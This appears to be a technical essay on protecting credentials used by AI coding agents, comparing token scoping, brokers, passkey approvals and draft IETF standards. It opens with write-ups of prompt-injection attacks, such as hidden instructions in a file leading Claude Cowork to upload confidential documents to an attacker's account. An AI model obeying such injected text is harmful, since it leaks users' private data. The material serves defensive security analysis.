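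In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed a way around the list. The security firm gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and a file with hidden instructions, then asked it to analyse the documents. The hidden instructions included an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account, which Cowork used to upload a loan estimate to that account without asking the user for approval. The estimate contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

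The researchers ran this test on Claude Haiku. In a second test, with a malicious guide for software developers, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 sent out customer records the same way. PromptArmor says another researcher, Johann Rehberger, had already reported the underlying flaw in Claude's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic began updating the virtual machine to restrict file access after the Cowork report.

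The user's own credential stayed secret, and the attacker didn't need it. Anthropic's API received a valid key and stored the file in that key's account, as it would for any customer.

| Protection | GitHub MCP | Comment and Control | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret kept outside the agent's environment | No effect | Stops the theft, but not misuse of the agent's tools | No effect |
| Token tied to a hardware key | No effect | A stolen copy fails elsewhere, if the service supports such tokens | No effect |
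| Short lifetime | No effect | Limits how long a stolen copy works | No effect |
| Token limited to one repository | Stops the attack | Reduces what a stolen token can reach | No effect |
| Check on which account a request uses | No effect | No effect | Stops the upload |

### Narrower tokens

The agent in Invariant Labs' demonstration could not have read the private repositories if its token had covered only the public one. A narrow token also limits the damage from an agent's mistakes, because requests outside the token's scope fail regardless of why the agent made them.

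Restricting an agent to one repository also blocks some legitimate work. A fault in a shop's website may come from a library in another repository, and an agent with access to only one of them can't trace the fault to its source. Invariant Labs says token permissions are often too rigid for this reason. It proposes a rule, enforced while the agent runs, that lets the agent work in any repository but only one per session. The rule still prevents the agent from comparing two repositories, and private data could leak between them if the agent saved notes in one session and read them in the next. Invariant Labs sells the software that enforces the rule and gives no figures on how much ordinary work the rule would block.

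The operator can limit the types of query the agent can run on a database. A read-only login prevents the example agent from deleting orders, but not from reading them all. The operator could also hide customers' names and addresses, but then if the website crashed whenever a name contained an apostrophe, the agent couldn't see why.

### A test of narrow permissions against a hijacked agent

Dantuluri and Sundi built their broker to a demanding standard. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model produces, and they ask whether the agent can still exceed what someone delegated to it. The broker is about 160 lines of Python, and it works like this:

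1. A person's login is the source of the first token, and each agent has its own identity.

2. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a narrower token that works only for the receiving agent.

3. Every tool call goes through the broker. It checks the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked it, which agent is presenting it and whether its restrictions allow the action. It doesn't consult a model.

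4. The broker adds each decision to a log, with the chain of delegations behind it.

The broker was compared with a system that follows common practice. That system gives one broad bearer token to the main agent, which passes it on unchanged, and the model decides whether an action is allowed. Both systems were tested against four attacks: misusing an agent's authority through injected text, replaying a stolen token, acquiring extra permissions and taking over a sub-agent. All four succeeded against the ordinary system and failed against the broker.

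They also checked whether popular frameworks prevent such attacks by default. LangGraph, run with a scripted agent in place of a model, carried out calls outside the agent's task. They only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in limits either.

The broker must have blocked the injected-text attack only because the narrower token didn't permit the action. Dantuluri and Sundi define that attack as one in which "the agent is authorized; the use is not intended." A broker that checks only permissions can't detect an unintended use of a permission the agent has.

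They found that a hijacked sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, but this count has the same limit, because the test treated each pair of a tool and a resource as one action. "Push to acme/shop" would count as one action whether the agent pushed a bug fix or a list of customers. The team did not test a live model and names that as future work. Issuing a narrower token took only about 5.4 microseconds, so speed is not an obstacle.

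### Destinations set by the harness

In Ganesan's design, the model can request an action but can't specify which site the signature is for. The harness takes the site's identity from the live connection, as a browser does for a passkey, so a fake GitHub site can't obtain a usable signature. Ganesan concedes that an agent compromised by prompt injection can still misuse any service its mandate permits.

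A harness can also block all traffic to sites outside an approved list. This prevents the agent from sending files directly to an attacker's server, but it interrupts ordinary work when a coding agent needs to install packages or read documentation from a site that isn't on the list. Each interruption is a reason to add another site.

In all three cases, the data left through a service the agent needed to reach, GitHub in two of them and Anthropic's API in the third. Anyone approving a site should therefore consider who else could receive data there, as well as whether the site itself is trustworthy. GitHub is unsafe by this standard because others could receive data through it, but the example agent can't do its job without it.

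### Which account a request uses

The Cowork upload would have failed if something between the agent and Anthropic had checked whose key it carried. An injecting proxy can do this by removing any credential the agent supplies and adding the user's. The file would then have gone to the user's account, where the attacker's key couldn't retrieve it.

Beyond Identity, which sells authentication products, claims in *The Attacker Gave Claude Their API Key* that the attack would have failed if Claude's requests had needed a signature from a private key held in the legitimate machine's hardware. That would work only if Anthropic's API refused ordinary keys from every customer, including the attacker, or if a gateway on the victim's side blocked unsigned requests.

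Even then, a gateway that signs whatever the agent sends would also sign the upload. The gateway also has to check or replace the attacker's key, which an ordinary proxy can do without any hardware. Beyond Identity also suggests a policy against unapproved uploads, which would be more likely to work, but it reports no test of either measure.

A proxy that replaces the authorization header can miss a credential elsewhere in the request. For instance, cloud storage services can issue links that contain permission to upload, and anyone who has such a link can use it. Replacing the header also does not stop an agent from posting private data publicly under the right account, as an agent did in the GitHub demonstration.

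Some legitimate work requires other accounts. To fix a fault in a login page, the example agent may have to send wrong passwords and log in as several test customers. The operator can exempt the test server from the check, as long as outsiders can't read what the agent stores there.

### Spending and rate limits

The intruder who took METR's API key ran up about $600,000 in model usage in three weeks, or roughly $29,000 a day. A daily limit of $500 would have capped the total at about $10,500. But METR runs large evaluations, so a limit that low might have stopped its own work early in the day.

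Limits on particular actions are easier to set. The attacker in the Azure case tried to delete more than 100 storage accounts in about seven minutes. Few agents need to delete even one, so a limit of one deletion an hour would rarely have blocked legitimate work and would have given the owner time to react.

For the example agent's database, suppose the broker allows 60 queries an hour and returns at most 100 rows for each. Copying a table of 50,000 customers would then take at least:

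50,000 / (60 × 100) ≈ 8.3 hours

Someone might notice the copying in that time. But a legitimate query that examines every order from the past month would also take hours, unless the database does the counting and returns only a total. The broker must also count the queries of any sub-agents the agent starts, or ten of them could finish the copy in 50 minutes.

These limits slow down bulk theft and destruction, whether the agent is confused or hijacked. They do little to prevent a leak that needs only a few requests, such as the salary leak in Invariant Labs' demonstration. There is little evidence of how well they work for agents.

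### Rules on where data may go

A different approach is to track where information came from and restrict where it can go. Dantuluri and Sundi summarise two systems from 2025 that do this. CaMeL works out the steps from the user's request before the agent sees any outside text, then holds the agent to that plan. FIDES labels data as confidential or untrusted and keeps the labels attached as the agent works, so that ordinary software can block a forbidden transfer.

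For the example agent, a simple rule would be that nothing from the orders table may reach a public repository. This would block the leak that two narrow tokens allow. But the agent reads the orders to find a fault, and everything it writes afterwards may depend on what it read. A strict system would therefore have to label the bug fix as confidential and refuse to publish it.

The operator can reduce the problem by splitting the work between two agents. One reads the database and fills in a short form, and the other sees only the form and writes the fix. If the form holds one of 200 error codes, one of 500 file names and a line number up to 10,000, the most information it can carry is:

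log₂(200 × 500 × 10,000) ≈ 30 bits

That is slightly less than a ten-digit phone number, which needs about 33 bits. A hijacked agent could still leak a customer's details over several forms, but not the whole table in one pull request. The harness must reject any form that contains free text, so the second agent also loses the explanation a person would have written, which will make some faults harder to fix.

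Rules based on the source of an instruction don't help with mistakes. If an agent misunderstands its user and deletes the wrong branch, the rules aren't triggered because the instructions came from a trusted source.

### Approval of a single action

When an action is on the approval list, the authenticator in Ganesan's design sends a summary of it to a person's phone. The person approves with a passkey, which signs a hash of that exact action. The agent can't reuse the approval or apply it to another action, and malware on the developer's computer can't forge it. The approval step would stop a harmful action that every other limit allows, if the person recognises it as harmful.

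Frequent approval requests hold up work that would otherwise run unattended, and people may stop reading them. In the GitHub demonstration, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring what the agent does, but it gives no figure. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes this as the researchers' suspicion. The claim is plausible but weak evidence of approval fatigue, and it comes from a company that sells an alternative to manual approval.

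Simple arithmetic suggests why fatigue is likely. If an agent asks 200 times a day and each request takes ten seconds to read properly, the developer spends 33 minutes a day on approvals, nearly all for harmless actions. Suppose a tired developer approves a harmful request 5% of the time. A hijacked agent that asks 14 times has a better than even chance of getting through:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

This assumes that each decision is independent and that earlier refusals don't make the developer suspicious. A broker can help by suspending the agent after two or three refusals. It can also ask for approval only when an action is hard to undo, which might cut 200 requests a day to five.

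Even a careful person can approve malicious text. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks on workflows that start only after a project member has reviewed an outsider's text. The attacker can hide instructions in parts the web page doesn't display, or change the text after the review. It is safer for a person to approve the agent's finished action than the text the agent will read, because the person sees the result and any later change to it invalidates the signature.

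The timing of the approval matters too. Many teams already have a second engineer review each pull request before merging it into the main code. That review could catch a back door the example agent had added, but it would come too late to stop a leak through a public repository, where anyone can read a pull request as soon as the agent opens it.

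## Complete designs and how far they have been built

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator is the most complete published attempt to combine a broker, hardware keys, short-lived tokens, scope limits and human approval. His paper, dated November 2026, describes the design and argues informally that it is secure, but he has not yet built a full version.

### One push through the Agent Authenticator

If GitHub supported this design and the example agent pushed a bug fix to acme/shop from a developer's laptop, the process would involve four keys, none of which the agent could read.

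| Key | Where it is | How long it lasts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The developer's passkey device, such as a phone | Long-lived | Signs the mandate and any later approvals |
| Broker's identity key | The laptop's TPM | The life of the laptop | Identifies the broker |
| Agent credential key | The laptop's TPM, one for each agent and service | Until the mandate expires or someone revokes it | Signs the agent's logins to GitHub |
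| Evidence key | The laptop's TPM | Replaced at regular intervals | Signs the record of the agent's actions |

The approver key is an ordinary passkey, which the developer unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. At enrolment, the developer uses it to sign a mandate that specifies the agent's key, the broker, the weakest key storage the developer accepts, and the services and actions allowed. The mandate also states which actions need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate, and when the mandate ends. The example agent's mandate might allow pushes to acme/shop until Friday but require fresh approval for any push to the main branch.

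Passkeys normally sign a random challenge from a website. Ganesan replaces the random value with a hash of the mandate:

challenge = H(mandate)

Existing passkey devices can sign mandates without changes. But the device's prompt typically shows only a site's name, so the developer must trust the program that displays the mandate's text.

When the agent runs the push, the harness connects to GitHub and takes the site's identity from the live connection. GitHub sends a challenge. The broker checks that the mandate covers this action and is still in force, and asks the developer for approval if the mandate requires it. The broker then fills in a structure called AgentData, which the TPM signs with the agent's GitHub key.

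| AgentData field | Value for this push |
|---|---|
| Service and origin | github.com, supplied by the harness |
| Challenge | The value GitHub just sent |
| Credential | The identifier of the agent's GitHub key |
| Mandate | The hash of the signed mandate |
| Assurance level | AL2, meaning a key in a hardware chip |
| Counter | 42, one more than last time |
| Action | Push to a branch of acme/shop |
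| Flag mb | Yes: the action is within the mandate |
| Flag ha | No: nobody has approved this particular action |

GitHub then makes nine checks, in this order:

1. The credential exists and nobody has revoked it.
2. The service and origin are GitHub's own.
3. The challenge is recent and unused.
4. The signature is valid.
5. The counter has gone up.
6. The mandate's hash matches the one GitHub registered, and the mandate has not expired.
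7. The mandate permits the action.
8. The assurance level satisfies both the mandate and GitHub's own policy.
9. A valid approval of this exact action is attached, if one is necessary.

If the counter has not gone up, GitHub treats the key as cloned and revokes the credential. Outsiders can't trigger this on purpose, because a replayed login fails at the third check and a forged one at the fourth, before GitHub checks the counter. The agent could still trigger it by accident if it runs two git commands at once and GitHub receives login 42 before login 41, since login 41 will then look as if it came from a cloned key. To prevent this, the broker would have to wait for each reply before signing the next login, or GitHub would have to accept logins that arrive slightly out of order.

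After the ninth check, GitHub issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key with DPoP. For pushes over HTTPS, Ganesan proposes passing the token to git through a credential helper, a program that git calls to get a password. But the agent starts git, and any other program the agent runs can request the token from the helper in the same way. Standard git also doesn't produce DPoP proofs, so either GitHub has to accept the token without a proof, which makes it a bearer token until it expires, or the harness has to send the push itself and add the proofs.

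Ganesan's other option for git is SSH, with a modified ssh-agent that includes the mandate's hash in its signatures. Git then receives no token, so SSH looks better for this agent, but GitHub would have to support a new type of key.

The broker also records each action it signs or refuses, with the agent, mandate, target and outcome. It signs each entry with the evidence key and chains the entries with hashes, as a TPM does with boot measurements. Each login includes the latest hash in the chain, so GitHub has its own evidence if somebody later rewrites the laptop's copy. The broker also periodically registers the latest hash with an outside log. An administrator can stop the broker, but this leaves a gap in its regular signed heartbeat. Actions that need no credential, such as editing a file, appear in the record only if the harness reports them, and Ganesan labels those entries separately.

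A push therefore needs at least three signatures from the chip, one each for the login, a DPoP proof and the record. The TPM that Sambrook and Sovio timed took 341 milliseconds per signature, so three would add about a second. An agent that made 60 requests a minute, each with a proof and a record entry, would keep that chip busy for about 41 seconds of every minute.

### Assurance levels

Every manufacturer has its own attestation format, so the broker converts the evidence into a standard format with one of four levels, which a verifier checks. Services then don't have to support each manufacturer's format.

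| Level | Where the key is | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 | In a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, AWS Nitro |
| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, on a machine that does not isolate the agent's code | TPM 2.0, Apple's Secure Enclave |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or only a cloud workload identity | |
| AL0 | In ordinary software | |

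A service can then set a simple rule, such as requiring AL2 and human approval to publish a package. Sending only the level also reveals less than sending the full attestation, which would let different services recognise the same machine.

However, a single number doesn't show which chip holds the key. If a chip model is found to generate weak keys, as Infineon's was in 2017, a service that receives only "AL2" can't refuse that model, so the verifier has to. The ranking is also debatable. AL3 is the highest level, but TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server can forge its attestations. For an operator who doubts a data centre's physical security, a laptop's TPM at AL2 may be a safer place for a key.

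### Five incidents on paper

Ganesan compared the design with five real incidents. The outcomes are his own qualitative judgments from the incident reports, with no measurements behind them.

| Incident | Ganesan's verdict | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious bug report on GitHub | Contained | The mandate limits the agent to named repositories |
| Comment and Control | Blocked | The agent's environment holds no secrets |
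| Flaws in coding agents' own safeguards | Contained | The broker enforces policy outside the agent |
| Nx theft | Blocked | There are no credentials on disk to collect |
| Shai-Hulud worm | Blocked | Each publication needs human approval, and credentials don't work on other machines |

The verdict on Shai-Hulud depends most heavily on conditions that the paper excludes or admits are weak. The worm arrives in a package that the agent installs, so the broker's lineage check doesn't stop it from submitting a request to publish an infected version of one of the developer's packages. The request goes to the developer's phone, and the infected version is published only if they approve it.

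The threat model leaves out approvers who knowingly approve harmful actions, but a careless one is enough. Suppose developers wrongly approve 5% of unexpected releases, the worm asks each infected developer once, and each infected release reaches k other developers who publish packages. The worm keeps spreading if:

0.05 × k > 1, so k > 20

A popular package could reach more than 20. The worm could also add its code to the project's files and wait for the developer to approve a release they had already planned, so the approval would be genuine and cover the right package. An intruder with administrator access could do the same and could also get signatures for every action that needs no approval, but it still couldn't forge an approval.

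"Contained" would be a fairer verdict. The design would slow the worm considerably, because a stolen publishing token would be useless elsewhere. The verdict on Nx is firmer because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention, but it holds only if the developer has deleted every old token from the machine.

### Permissions that shrink during a task

Ganesan's mandate permits the same actions until it ends, regardless of what the agent reads. Silverlock's reference architecture for Cloudflare includes a mechanism, the Trust Ratchet, that removes permissions as the task proceeds.

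For the example agent, the operator could declare that reading the orders table ends its right to push to any public repository. When the agent queries the table, the harness releases the answer only after every component that enforces the rules has confirmed the new restriction. The agent regains the permission only in a newly authorised task.

As with systems that label data, the agent then can't publish the fix it has just worked out. A second task would have to publish it, and any notes passed to that task would carry the same restriction unless an authorised step cleared them. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad rule will block harmless work along with attacks.

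### Draft standards

A service is more likely to support agents' keys if it can follow a published standard. Most of the current work on such standards is at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where anyone can submit a draft. Drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them, and many never become standards.

The most established of these designs is AIMS (Agent Identity Management System), by Kasselman and colleagues. It combines existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE and defines no new protocol. *Assembly Required*, an IDPro piece by people behind the AIMS draft, explains that the necessary standards already exist but have not been put together.

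The July 2026 text of AIMS calls static API keys an antipattern and forbids the language model any access to credentials. However, AIMS defines the agent as the program that calls the model, and the rule doesn't mention other programs the agent starts, such as a malicious installation script. Hardware keys are optional, but authorisation must come from the server that issues the tokens, so clicking "allow" in the agent's own window doesn't count. That server can send the user a notification, but Kasselman and colleagues note that the existing protocol for this is poorly suited to an agent that needs approval in the middle of a task.

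AAuth, by contrast, is a new protocol that replaces bearer tokens and shared secrets with a signature on every request (Hardt, 2026, *AAuth Protocol*). According to Ganesan, each agent has its own key and attestation is optional. The signatures follow a standard that lets them also cover a hash of the request's body, which DPoP leaves out. AAuth's main disadvantage is that services would have to adopt a protocol that few, if any, support today.

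In *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity*, Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary (2026) question the need for frequent rotation. They argue that operators rotate keys mainly because software keys can be copied. If a key can't leave the hardware, and the hardware lets it sign only while approved software is running, the credential needs no expiry date. It stops working without a revocation message when the conditions are no longer met, and a service can check it even when the issuer is offline.

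This scheme has several gaps. A failed condition blocks the next signature but doesn't close a connection that is already open. A virtual machine's TPM exists in software, so a snapshot of the machine may contain a copy of the key. The paper acknowledges both problems and doesn't recommend the scheme for very short-lived programs without hardware of their own. It also leaves scope, delegation and human approval to other standards. It allows an agent to work with advance permission while its user is away but says this period should be short, and a coding agent may spend most of its time working that way.

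Hardware flaws are another reason to keep expiry dates, because an attacker who extracted a key through a flaw like EUCLEAK could use it indefinitely if it never expired. A newer draft, *Condition-Bound Keys for Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and DPoP* (Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026), extends the approach to the two standard ways of tying OAuth tokens to keys.

Companies that want central control may find the identity assertion grant, known as ID-JAG, more useful. Normally, when one application gets access to another through OAuth, the company's login system doesn't see the connection. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, make the login system part of the exchange:

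1. The user signs in to the agent's application through the company's login system.
2. The application asks that system for a signed grant, which names the user, the application and the service it wants to reach.
3. It presents the grant to the service's own issuer.
4. The issuer applies its own policy and, if satisfied, returns an access token. The user doesn't see a separate consent screen.

The company can then decide in one place which services an agent may reach. Ganesan points out that the grant depends on the user's login session and contains no evidence about where the agent's key is or what software is running. His design would supply that evidence alongside the grant.

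MCP's authorisation rules use ID-JAG for companies that want this control. They also provide scopes and expiry dates, but Ganesan notes that they use bearer tokens by default and don't address where a client keeps its keys. Silverlock adds that they apply to servers reached over HTTP and don't cover individual tools or their arguments.

A proposed MCP extension would let agents log in with a workload identity. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes a compatible scheme for platforms that host many agents for each customer. The scheme's premise is that the person who creates an agent usually can't issue credentials for the services it needs, so all of a customer's agents end up sharing one credential. Carleton works at Anthropic but states in the draft that it doesn't represent the company's position.

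In Carleton's scheme, an administrator configures each service once to trust the platform. The platform then signs a short statement for each agent, valid for five minutes in the draft's example, and the service accepts new agents without registering them. The statement is still a bearer credential, and the draft leaves binding it to a key for later.

Carleton and Ganesan disagree about who should admit a new agent. Ganesan wants a person to sign for every one, while Carleton thinks such steps don't happen in practice. Carleton is probably right about large companies, where staff may create agents for every channel and repository. A workable compromise might be for a person to sign a mandate for each type of agent and for the platform to vouch for each individual agent.

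| Draft or standard | What it adds | What it leaves out or makes optional | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | A way to combine existing standards | Hardware keys are optional | The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted it and replaced version 03 with its own draft by September 2026 |
| AAuth | A signature on every request | Attestation is optional | Version 11, 25 September 2026, an individual's draft |
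| Condition-bounded credentials | Hardware keys that work only under set conditions | Scope, delegation and approval | Version 01, 6 July 2026, an individual draft |
| ID-JAG | Central control over which services an agent can reach | Evidence about key storage and software | Version 04, 21 May 2026, a draft of the OAuth working group |
| MCP authorisation | Scopes and expiry for tool servers | Key storage and rules for individual tools | Published, with extensions still in progress |
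| Workload Authorization Grant | Access for new agents without registration | Binding to a key, and acting for a user | Version 00, August 2026, an individual's draft |

Two other bodies are at an earlier stage, and Ganesan cites no finished specification for agents from either. He reports that the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has formed working groups on how agents authenticate and how people delegate purchases to them. The US standards agency NIST has begun a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and he cites its concept paper and a summary of the comments.

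### What companies already offer

The table compares systems available now on the four powers over a credential. It relies mainly on the makers' documentation, along with Pluto Security's outside test of Anthropic's vault.

| System | Use | Read | Copy elsewhere | Manage | What does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker sandboxes | Yes | No, unless a kit passes the real token in | No, with the same exception | If the token allows it | Bearer token behind a proxy |
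| Anthropic Managed Agents, with a vault | Yes | No | No | If the token allows it | Bearer token behind a proxy |
| Corvic Security Vault | Yes | No, in the company's own test | No, in the same test | If the credential allows it | Bearer credential behind a proxy |
| HashiCorp Vault, temporary database accounts | Yes | Yes, for the program that receives the password | Until Vault deletes the account | No, if the broker keeps the Vault login | Temporary password |
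| SPIRE | Yes | Yes, for the program that receives the key | Until the certificate expires | No | Private key in ordinary memory |
| Chrome's device-bound sessions | Yes | The cookie, but not the key | For a few minutes | If the website allows it | Hardware key that renews a bearer cookie |
| Amazon CloudHSM, with a shared key | Yes | No | No | No | Hardware key |

The three products that hide credentials from agents all keep a bearer token or similar secret behind a proxy. Of the systems in this section, only Chrome and CloudHSM rely on hardware keys, and neither was designed for agents.

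Large vendors also sell ways to register and supervise agents. According to Ganesan's summary of their material, Microsoft lists agents in a company's directory with a person responsible for each, DigiCert issues certificates to agents, and Cisco's Duo authorises every tool call at a gateway. Ganesan knows of no product that ties an agent's key to both attested hardware and a mandate signed with a passkey.

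An operator can already build part of this for the example agent. GitHub accepts SSH keys, including deploy keys that cover a single repository. If the broker keeps such a key in a TPM, the agent can push code but nobody can copy the key. The Postgres login can use a client certificate whose key is protected the same way. Opening a pull request still requires GitHub's API, and therefore a bearer token behind a proxy.

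### Obstacles to adoption

The biggest obstacle is the number of services that accept only a static key. About half of the MCP servers in Skverer's survey relied on static keys. No broker can turn such a key into a key-bound token, because the service would still accept a copy of the static key.

For these services, the broker in Ganesan's design obtains an ordinary token, keeps it away from the model and records the action at AL1 or lower. A pull request opened by the example agent today would therefore count as AL1, even on a laptop with a good TPM. The mandate and the record would still be useful, but the broker would protect the token in much the same way as Docker's proxy does.

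Services also have little reason to add support first. GitHub would gain almost nothing from checking AgentData until many developers had brokers that produced it, and developers have no use for such a broker until GitHub accepts its signatures. Ganesan tries to reduce the work of adoption by building on OAuth, SSH and git, which GitHub already supports. Browser makers avoided this problem with device-bound sessions partly because Google controls both Chrome and a very large service.

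No one knows how well the complete design would work. Ganesan plans versions for Linux, macOS and one cloud enclave, along with a formal proof of the design's main security properties. He also says that user studies are needed to show whether people read approval requests carefully, and his conclusion about Shai-Hulud depends on whether they do. Until this work is done, an operator choosing a system has measurements for some of the parts, such as the speed of a TPM, but none for the whole design.
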